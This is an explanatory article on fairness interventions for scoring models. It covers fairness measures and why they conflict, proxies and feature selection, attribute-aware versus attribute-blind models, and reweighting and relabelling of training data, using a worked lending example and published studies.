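# Fairness interventions before and after training: cleaning the data, choosing features and adjusting a model's outputs by group

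## Where fairness can be adjusted and how it is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether statistical models treat groups of people differently, and what developers can do about it. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or nationality. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare offices use models to score people, and a model can be accurate overall while rejecting far more of the deserving people in one group than in another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

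Developers who find a gap between groups can change the training data before training, which is called pre-processing, or change how the model learns. They can also change a trained model's scores, decisions or rankings without retraining it, which is called post-processing.

### From records to decisions

A scoring model begins with records of past cases. A lender's records hold some features of each borrower, such as income and credit history, together with the outcome: the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm uses the records to find a function that turns features into a score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe the best possible score as the share of people with given features who have the outcome:

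r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

where X stands for the features and Y = 1 for repayment. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same, it is 50%. The chapter's own credit illustration assumes that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, and on that assumption lending breaks even only at a score of 6/7, about 86%.

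Developers can intervene in the training data, the training procedure or the model's outputs. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a paper on IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, bases the choice on what the developer can access. Pre-processing changes the training data, so it requires the data and permission to alter them. It does not require control over the training algorithm, so an organisation that owns data can alter them before passing them to whoever builds the model. An in-training constraint, also called in-processing, adds a fairness condition or penalty to the training procedure, so it requires the training code as well as the data.

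Post-processing doesn't require access to a model's features or code. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed that a developer can work out the adjustment from a sample that lists only each person's score, group and outcome. After that, the system needs only the score and group of each new applicant. A bank that buys its scores from a credit bureau can therefore use this method, but it must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

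### A lender with 1,000 borrowers

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers in two groups and runs a classifier on them to see which ones the classifier would have approved.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid | 300 | 100 |
| Defaulted | 300 | 300 |
| Repayers the classifier approves | 240 | 50 |
| Defaulters the classifier approves | 60 | 30 |
| All approvals | 300 | 80 |

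Among people who once received a loan, the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness in machine learning* that applicants whom a lender refuses are under-represented in its later repayment data, so the 25% may be wrong for the whole set of people in group B who might apply.

The classifier is right about 480 of the 600 people in A and 320 of the 400 in B, or 80% of each group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find no difference between them. But 270 of the 320 correct decisions in B are refusals of people who defaulted, and a lender could reach 75% accuracy in that group by refusing everyone.

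### Four measures

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions. With D = 1 for an approval and G for the group,

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The classifier approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 0.4, well below the four-fifths threshold familiar from US discrimination law. These rates can be computed without knowing who would have repaid. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on the measure.

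Hardt, Price and Srebro think demographic parity is seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, so long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if 50% of A and 25% of B would repay, a lender who approved exactly those people would violate demographic parity.

Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who had the same outcome:

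P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

This requires equal true positive rates (the share of repayers, y = 1, who get a loan) and equal false positive rates (the share of defaulters, y = 0, who get one). In the example, the true positive rates are 80% (240 of 300) for group A and 50% (50 of 100) for group B, and the false positive rates are 20% (60 of 300) and 10% (30 of 300). Both rates are lower for group B. A perfect classifier passes this test whatever the base rates.

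Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, with no requirement about people who would default. The classifier in the example refuses one in five of A's repayers and half of B's, so it misses equal opportunity by 30 percentage points.

Equalized odds and equal opportunity both measure errors against the recorded outcome, as if it were the truth about what a person deserves. The *Classification* chapter argues that equal error rates do no good when the recorded outcomes reflect past injustice, though the same objection applies to any model trained on them.

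Calibration within groups concerns the score. If S is the score, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

for every value s, so that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of repayment in either group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why it matters: without it, anyone who makes decisions from the score has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

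The example gives only approvals and refusals, but the test still applies because a decision is a score with two values. Among people the classifier approves, 80% repaid in group A (240 of 300) and 62.5% in group B (50 of 80). Among those it refuses, 20% repaid in group A and 15.6% in group B. The decisions fail the test because an approval is weaker evidence of repayment in group B than in group A.

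Every gap in this example could arise even if the underlying score is perfectly calibrated and everybody faces the same 50% threshold. If the approved people in A have an average score of 80% and those in B an average of 62.5%, the result is exactly the table above.

Ordinary training also tends to produce calibration without a fairness intervention. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a random forest to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. With no such intervention, the model was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This generally happens only if the features reveal group membership. When it does happen, requiring calibration changes the model rather little.

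All these figures are estimates from a sample, and small groups make them unreliable. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed limit raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and recommends statistical tests suited to the size of the group. For the lender, a rough 95% interval around the 30-point gap in true positive rates runs from 19 to 41 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If group B had contained only 10 repayers and the classifier had approved 5 of them, the interval would have run from about −1 to 61 points, which includes zero.

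### Why the measures conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average in both groups among people who do not. The last two extend equal error rates from decisions to scores.

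The lender's numbers are enough to see why. Let x be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate, so

0.50x + 0.50y = 0.50 in group A
0.25x + 0.75y = 0.25 in group B

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Every repayer must score 100% and every defaulter zero.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions. Her version of the calibration condition is predictive parity, under which an approval carries the same chance of repayment in each group. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved people who repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. In any group,

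FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10, as in the table. If the lender raises group B's PPV and TPR to 80% each, matching group A's, then B's false positive rate must be 6.7%, while A's is 20%. With unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold exactly.

The COMPAS dispute is an example, though a "positive" decision there is a high-risk rating, which is unfavourable to the defendant. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score had marked Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the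 Black and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, and found that both claims held at the thresholds in dispute. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, equally predictive ratings made some disparity in error rates unavoidable.

Demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness criteria. Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ between groups, a score that is informative but imperfect can satisfy at most one of three criteria: demographic parity at every threshold, equalized odds at every threshold, and calibration. Bargh and colleagues give an example of a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. At their imaginary bank, 33% of 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages, compared with 10% of 2,000 young workers. The classifier approves 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. Approval rates and error rates match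 across the groups because the classifier is no better than random selection at identifying who will repay.

### What the conflict leaves open

These theorems concern exact equality, and narrowing the gap on one measure can still narrow it on another. Suppose the lender collects better information on group B and can now approve 80 of its 100 repayers instead of 50, while still approving 30 defaulters. The gap in true positive rates (equal opportunity) disappears, and the gap in approval rates (demographic parity) falls from 30 points to 22.5. The gap in repayment among approved people falls from 17.5 points to about 7, and the gap in false positive rates stays at 10. But the gap in the share of refused people who would have repaid grows from about 4 points to about 13, because that share is now only 6.9% in B (20 of 290), against 20% in A.

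Other changes improve some measures of fairness but worsen another. If the lender instead gave group B exactly A's error rates, approving 80 of its repayers and 60 of its defaulters, equalized odds would hold and the approval gap would halve to 15 points. But only 57% of the approved people in B would repay, against 80% in A, a wider gap than before.

Smola and Smola also calculate how much unfairness a classifier cannot avoid. For yes-or-no decisions, they add the gap in approval rates to the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This sum must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, a measure of how informative the decisions are in a group. For group A, that minimum is 0.25 × 60, or 15 points. The lender's classifier has a sum of 60 points, so the theorem leaves plenty of room to shrink both gaps together, though this lender's data may not allow it.

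How much small tolerances help is less settled. Bell, Bynum and Stoyanovich (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that when the criteria need only hold approximately, a large set of models satisfies several supposedly incompatible ones. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, likewise propose allowing a small difference in false negative rates, such as 5%, instead of requiring exact parity. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), kept calibration and asked only that a weighted sum of the error rates match across groups, but still found the combination problematic. These results are compatible, because Pleiss and colleagues required an exact match on fewer conditions rather than allowing a margin on every condition. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero,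 the criteria can be met together only in cases close to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

Bellamy and colleagues tried nine fairness methods on three standard datasets and noticed that their four fairness measures seemed to move together. This is encouraging for demographic parity and error rates, but it has no bearing on calibration because none of the four measures covers it.

Another way around the incompatibility, relevant to post-processing, is to require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decisions made by applying a threshold to it. The incompatibility applies when both are required of the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that the two requirements can both be met when they are separated in this way, but repayment rates among approved people then differ between groups.

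Which gap to tolerate depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses detention as an example of where false positive rates should be equal, since each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a follow-up check, missed cases may matter more than false positives. A physician who applies one threshold to every patient above all needs a calibrated score.

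## Removing sensitive attributes and selecting features

A developer can begin by deleting the sensitive attribute from the training data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. The resulting model is attribute-blind, meaning that it does not receive a person's group as an input when it scores them. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that researchers who disagree about how to define fairness agree that blinding alone will not prevent discriminatory effects.

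### Why the gap survives

Take the lender with 600 past borrowers in group A, half of whom repaid, and 400 in group B, a quarter of whom repaid. Suppose that once a borrower's group is known, nothing else in their record helps to predict repayment. Suppose also that the lender has two branches, and that 90% of A but only 10% of B apply at branch 1. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on the branch alone.

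| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers from group A | 540 | 60 |
| Borrowers from group B | 40 | 360 |
| Repaid | 280 | 120 |
| Share that repaid | 48.3% | 28.6% |

The model's best prediction for each applicant is the repayment rate of their branch. Nine in ten members of A get 48.3% and the rest get 28.6%, an average of about 46%. For B the proportions are reversed and the average is about 31%. The original gap between the groups was 25 points, and 16 points remain, although the branch has no effect on repayment.

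The branch is a proxy, a feature that reveals the sensitive attribute. Researchers also speak of redundant encoding, because the other columns still contain the information that the deleted column held. In this example the surviving gap has a simple formula. If ρ is the correlation between group and branch, each coded as 0 or 1, then

remaining gap = ρ² × original gap

Here ρ is 0.79 and ρ² is 0.63, which gives the 16 points. A correlation of 0.5 would leave about 6 points and one of 0.3 about 2. For a model with several features, the equivalent of ρ² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features together explain.

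Deleting the sensitive attribute also makes the scores wrong within each group. Everyone at branch 1 gets a score of 48%, but only 25% of the 40 members of B there repay. Everyone at branch 2 gets 29%, but half of the 60 members of A there repay. The errors here favour B, the group with the lower base rate, but with other data they can favour the group with the higher base rate.

### Detecting proxies

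A developer can test how much the remaining features reveal about the sensitive attribute by trying to predict it from them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, train a classifier to do this and measure its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lender's branch alone gives an AUC of 0.9. The test needs the sensitive attribute for at least a sample of people, so a developer who has deleted the column can't run it.

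A high AUC shows that proxies exist but doesn't identify them. For that, the developer can compute each feature's correlation with the attribute, or its mutual information:

I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) log₂ [ p(x, g) / (p(x) p(g)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of feature value x and group g. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about the group disappear when the feature becomes known. For the lender, the group carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty and the branch removes 0.51 of them. Mutual information also picks up relationships that correlation misses, such as a feature whose very high and very low values are both typical of one group.

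If a developer checks features one at a time, correlation and mutual information can both miss features that reveal the group only in combination. For example, two yes/no features might each be true of half of group A and half of group B. If the two answers always match in A and always differ in B, each feature has zero correlation and zero mutual information with group membership, but together they identify the group perfectly.

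Combinations of weak proxies are probably more common than that. Suppose each of 21 features is true of 60% of A and 40% of B, and the features are unrelated to one another within each group. Any one of them would leave only about 1 of the lender's 25 points. But a majority vote over all 21 correctly identifies the group of about 83% of people, and a vote over 101 such features does so for about 98%. Ceccon and colleagues give browsing history as a real example of a combination that reveals gender.

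Their experiments show when proxies do the most damage. They corrupted the training labels in datasets often used in fairness research, changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones for people in the disadvantaged group. They trained the models without the sensitive attribute as an input, then measured the gap in true positive rates between groups on test data with uncorrupted labels.

| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap, original labels | Gap, a fifth relabelled | Gap, all relabelled |
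|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 | 48 |
| Community crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult (census income), sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

When other features are strong proxies for the sensitive attribute, a model trained without that attribute can still learn to reject the group whose labels are wrong. COMPAS and Folktables had the weakest proxies, and none of the increases on those datasets was statistically significant.

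### Dropping features

The obvious next step is to delete the proxies too. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the attribute and retrained a classifier to predict the attribute, stopping when the classifier did no better than chance. As the proxies disappeared, corrupted labels widened the gap less, especially in the Adult data. This is partly because the effect of bad labels can't be confined to one group when features reveal little about group membership. In COMPAS, German credit and Folktables, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well. Narrowing the gap this way is levelling down, because one group loses without a matching gain for the other.

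Deleting every proxy can also leave a model with very little to predict from. If the lender removes the branch, the model gives all 1,000 people a score of 40%, and the gap is zero because the model no longer distinguishes between anyone. The branch carried no information apart from group, so that loss is easy to accept. Losing income is harder to accept because income may differ between groups and also affect whether a particular person can repay. Instead of deleting a feature, developers can change its values to weaken its link with group, which keeps some of the information.

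A less drastic method weighs each feature's contribution to accuracy against its contribution to unfairness. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, search for the feature set that maximises

accuracy − w × unfairness

The paper measures accuracy by AUC and tries six statistical measures of unfairness. The search subtracts w times the unfairness measure from AUC, and the developer chooses the weight w. If a feature would raise AUC by 0.02 and the unfairness measure by 0.05, the search rejects it at w = 1, where the net change is −0.03, and keeps it at w = 0.25, where the net change is +0.0075. Unlike proxy removal, this procedure can keep a feature strongly correlated with group if using it does not widen the measured gap.

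The number of possible subsets doubles with each feature, so for data with hundreds of columns statisticians use sparse models, which set most coefficients to exactly zero during fitting. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) add a fairness penalty to such a model. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use logistic regression with a penalty that grows with the correlation between predicted probabilities and group membership. They assume that the developer cannot observe group membership, so they estimate it from the features. In tests on data including Adult and COMPAS, they report much smaller group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy. The penalty acts during training, so their method is partly an in-training constraint.

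Lin and Booth also warn that selecting a few features can increase disparities if the features kept are the ones that reveal group membership. A sparse model of a lender's data that is limited to one feature might well keep the branch and discard several weaker features that distinguish between people in the same group. Feature selection therefore needs its own fairness check, even when its only purpose is to simplify a model.

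### Selecting features by people's judgements

All these methods evaluate a feature by its statistics. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) set out to measure whether people think it is right to use a feature. This concerns procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its results.

Two hundred US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each feature in two datasets. The COMPAS data had nine features for predicting reoffending, and a dataset of stops by New York police had 30 for predicting whether the person stopped was carrying an illegal weapon. The workers first said whether each feature was fair to use, then whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly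 rated high risk.

The score for a set of features F is strict:

process fairness of F = respondents who accept every feature in F / all respondents

If 90% accept one feature and 80% accept another, between 70% and 80% accept the pair. Adding a feature can never raise the score. It also lowers the score less when the set already contains something objectionable, because some of the people who would object to the new feature have already rejected the set. The researchers used this property, called submodularity, to find good feature sets quickly without training a model on every subset. They then compared the method with an exhaustive search of all 512 subsets of the COMPAS features, and of 65,536 subsets from the police data, and found that its results were close to optimal.

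Of the features in the COMPAS data, respondents rated the current charge and past offences as fairest, the juvenile record as less fair, and age, sex and race as least fair. The best feature set depended on what share of respondents the developer would allow to object. When the limit was zero, the set was empty. As the limit rose, the search first added the number of prior offences, which raised accuracy sharply, and then details of the charge, which raised it slightly. Once the limit reached 55%, the search replaced the charge details with age, and accuracy jumped again.

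Procedural fairness therefore reduces accuracy considerably. Across the 512 COMPAS classifiers, accuracy ranged from roughly 55% with no features to roughly 68%, and in the police data it ranged from 50% to about 75%. Much of the gain came from features that many people reject.

In both datasets, classifiers using feature sets with high process fairness also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the features people accepted happened to carry little information about race, and caution that this may not be true elsewhere. A classifier that uses no features has no gap, so the small gaps may partly reflect how little the most acceptable models distinguish between people.

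### When a blind model does worse

Deleting only the sensitive attribute usually reduces accuracy much less. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without race on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, and both were 76.8% accurate. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports an AUC of 0.75 with or without race. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, adding race to the best model left the AUC at 0.74 and did not improve calibration.

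But an overall figure can hide large changes for particular groups, partly because the same feature can mean different things in different groups. Wu and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors, in which the most talented people in a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits from finance will pick the less talented members of the minority.

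Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, turn this into a general argument against blinding. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the predictions themselves. A college that wants to admit more Black students still does best by predicting as accurately as possible which of them will succeed.

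Their evidence is a simulation of college admissions with records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges in the US. The models predicted who would finish with a grade average below 2.75. With every model, the college could admit from separate lists for Black and white applicants, so the comparison was about how well each model ranked applicants within each list. With the share of admitted students below 2.75 held at 14%, the class was 7% Black under the race-blind model, 11% under a model trained on high-school features adjusted to have equal averages in both groups, and 19% under the model that used race. High-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, and the race-blind model placed some Black applicants in the second-riskiest tenth when the model that used race correctly placed them in the safest. The sample of 469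 Black students is small, and the result assumes that college grades measure success fairly.

Blinding can also make individual outcomes less stable. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) trained ranking models repeatedly on random resamples of the same applicants. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants ranked in the top 20% every time. Removing race made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

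Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, studied a model that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from lung cancer screening. A person qualifies for screening if the estimate is at least 16.2 days. The model combines the risk of dying of lung cancer with life expectancy. African Americans had a 48% higher rate of lung cancer death than white people whose other risk factors were the same.

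When the researchers refitted the model without race, its other coefficients hardly changed, so they did not make up for the missing information. The model predicted only 72% of the lung cancer deaths that occurred among African Americans, though with a wide margin of error (52% to 100%). The number of African Americans who qualified for screening fell by 39%. Eligibility rose by 108% among Hispanic Americans and 73% among Asian Americans, because the model without race overestimated their risk. This is the reverse of the branch example, where removing the attribute raised the scores of the group with the lower base rate and so helped its members get loans. Screening goes to people with a high predicted risk, so the group with the higher risk loses out when the model treats its members as average.

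Keeping race in the model also has a drawback. African Americans have a shorter life expectancy, partly because of unequal access to care, and this reduces the estimated benefit of screening. Landy and colleagues therefore kept race in the estimate of cancer risk but calculated each minority patient's life expectancy twice, once using their recorded race and once as if they were white, and used whichever gave the larger benefit. African American eligibility rose by 13% compared with the original model, and nobody lost eligibility.

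The hospital study by Licoppe and colleagues suggests the opposite. Adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for white patients. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, the shifts for Black and Hispanic patients shrank but did not disappear. The shifts almost vanished when they shuffled the race labels.

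Much of the difference comes from what the models predict. The lung model predicts deaths, which do not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient. The hospital model predicts whether staff admitted someone, and they had admitted 43% of white patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. Some of that gap may reflect medical need that the other features miss, and some may reflect unequal treatment, which a model that uses race will reproduce more faithfully. An attribute-aware model fits each group's recorded outcomes more closely, which benefits the group only if the records are right.

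Using a sensitive attribute in a model also requires enough data from each group. In the colorectal cancer study, adding race alone reduced the differences in AUC between groups, partly because the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, a change well within the margin of error. Letting every feature have a different effect in each group, or fitting separate models, lowered the AUC for all groups, and most of all for minorities. These more complex models could in theory capture features that mean different things in different groups, but they have to estimate more from fewer patients.

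### Objections that do not depend on outcomes

The argument for aware prediction assumes that features should be chosen by their consequences. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compare procedural fairness with deontological ethics, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Applicants would still have grounds for complaint if a lender read their private messages, even if this improved its predictions of repayment in both groups and narrowed every gap between them.

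*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of survey research, lists eight properties that affect whether people consider a feature fair. They include its reliability, relevance and privacy, whether the person chose it, whether it results from membership of a sensitive group, and whether using it perpetuates a vicious cycle. A feature can be private or unchosen without correlating with a sensitive attribute, so a proxy test would not detect either problem.

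Surveys also show that these views would be hard to turn into a rule. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), most respondents judged half of the COMPAS inputs unfair for bail decisions, but there was no clear consensus on a number of features. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites earlier research in which very liberal respondents rated features as less fair for bail decisions than very conservative ones did. A developer who surveys a different population could therefore end up with a different model. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask.

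Their survey also suggests that many people's objections are not absolute. Respondents were more willing to accept a feature when told that it improved accuracy, and much less willing when told that it increased disparities. The ranking of the features stayed the same, so race remained among the least acceptable even when it improved predictions.

Choosing which features a model may use only partly controls how it makes decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, point out that two models can have similar gaps in error rates while relying on different features for different groups. For example, a model could use only features that everyone accepts and still, through a proxy for group membership, give prior offences more weight for one group than for another. Popoola and Sheppard measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction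 and penalise differences in those contributions between groups during training.

That remedy conflicts with the case for aware prediction, which depends on letting the same high-school result or smoking history count differently in different groups. Someone who thinks every patient's record should count the same way has a principled reason to take race out of the lung cancer model, but they also have to accept that 39% fewer African Americans would then qualify for screening, unless other measures make up the loss.

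## Reweighting, resampling and relabelling the training data

A developer can keep the features and instead change the outcomes that the model learns from, or how much each record counts. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three ways to do this. The developer can give records different weights, duplicate some records and drop others, or change some of the recorded outcomes (the labels). Each method makes outcome statistically independent of group in the training data, and the developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The developer needs the sensitive attribute to prepare the data, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

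### Reweighting

Reweighting gives a record from group g with outcome y the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The numerator is the share of records that would fall in this cell if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. In the lender's data, 60% of borrowers belong to group A and 40% of all borrowers repaid, so if group and repayment were unrelated, 24% of the records would be group A borrowers who repaid. The actual share is 30%, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.24/0.30 = 0.8.

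| | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Weight | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Weighted count | 240 | 360 | 160 | 240 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 40% in both groups (240 of 600 and 160 of 400), and the overall rate is still 40%. During training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each record by the weight, so a mistake about one of B's repayers counts twice as much as the same mistake about one of A's.

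Reweighting completely removes the score gap caused by a pure proxy. When the lender deleted the group column and trained on the branch alone, a 16-point gap in average scores remained. With these weights, the repayment rate is 40% at both branches, so the model gives everyone the same score. The method is simple and works with most training algorithms. Amsterdam used it on a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

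### Resampling and relabelling

For training algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders change the number of records in each cell to match the weighted counts in the table. The lender would drop 60 of A's repayers and 60 of B's defaulters, and add 60 duplicate records of A's defaulters and 60 of B's repayers. Uniform sampling picks the records at random. Preferential sampling first trains a model to score everyone, then drops or copies the records closest to the decision boundary, such as the repayers in A with the lowest scores. Kamiran and Calders reason that discrimination is most likely to have decided the borderline cases. In theory, the right sampling rates can produce the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness condition, but the rates here are chosen only to make group and repayment independent in the training data.

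Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, keeps every record once and changes some outcomes. The number of pairs to change is

M = gap in repayment rates × N(A) × N(B) / N = 0.25 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 60

where N counts records. A preliminary model scores all the borrowers. The lender then marks the 60 highest-scoring defaulters in B as repayers and the 60 lowest-scoring repayers in A as defaulters. This produces the same four counts as before, 240, 360, 160 and 240, with the fewest changes that keep the overall repayment rate the same.

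The new labels can look inconsistent, because a person with a lower score may get the better label. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, of whom four of the five men and two of the five women were hired. Changing one pair of labels makes the hiring rates equal. The procedure marks as hired a rejected woman to whom the preliminary model gave a 40% chance of being hired, and as rejected a hired man to whom it gave 69%.

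They tested all these methods on three datasets and measured the results on unaltered records. On the Adult census data, a decision tree predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Deleting sex from the data left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than reweighting and uniform sampling.

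Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the records are right. Kamiran and Calders prove that even a perfect classifier that gives up its errorless predictions to reach demographic parity, while approving the same number of people, loses accuracy of

2 × (share in A) × (share in B) × gap

For the lender this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 12%. That is 120 people out of 1,000, which is also the number of labels that massaging changes.

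### Equal data, unequal decisions

Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on discrimination-free data is "likely" to make less discriminatory predictions. The lender example shows how the method can fail. Suppose the lender's only feature is whether a borrower has a high income, and the original classifier approved exactly the people with high incomes: 240 repayers and 60 defaulters in A, and 50 repayers and 30 defaulters in B.

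Without weights, 76% of high-income borrowers repaid, compared with 18% of the rest. With weights, the figures become 74% and 20%. At a 50% threshold, both models approve high-income borrowers and refuse everyone else, so the lender still approves 50% of A and 20% of B. The weights made repayment independent of group, but high incomes are still more common in A.

Giving the model each person's group as an input does not help in this case. Its average score would be 43.5% in A and 37% in B, much closer than the original 50% and 25%. (Both averages would be 40% if real applicants came in the weighted proportions, but they don't.) Yet in each group, high-income borrowers would still score above 50% and everyone else below it, so the decisions would not change.

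In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) study this problem in general, asking when a model's predictions differ between groups more than its training labels do. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, using only their degree. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. 80% of the men and 20% of the women studied mathematics, and the rest studied statistics, so the pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 points. But the most accurate yes-or-no model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 points.

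Average scores can also differ by group before any threshold is applied. In another of their examples, equal shares of men and women pass a final music test, so the labels are independent of sex. The model predicts the result from an earlier test that 100% of musically gifted men pass but only 90% of gifted women. Its average score is about 4 points lower for women than for men, because the early test result doesn't distinguish between failure due to low ability and failure due to the test's bias.

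If the model also sees sex, it can make that distinction, and the gap in average scores disappears. The predicted chance rises from 10% to 14% for women who failed the early test and falls from 90.5% to 90.3% for women who passed it. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works whenever the best prediction under the training objective is the expected outcome, though a threshold applied afterwards can bring the gap back. Kamiran and Calders prefer a model that does not use the sensitive attribute when it makes predictions, which rules out this remedy.

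More recent methods take the model's behaviour into account when choosing weights. The original formula gives all 100 of B's repayers the same weight, whatever their features. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how removing each record would change the model's errors in each group, then reduce the weight of records that help the advantaged group at the expense of the other. They tested two versions on seven datasets with four fairness measures. Of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure, one version cut the gap by more than half in 17 and the other in 19. The method counts errors against the recorded labels, so it relies on those labels being right.

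### Weights in very flexible models

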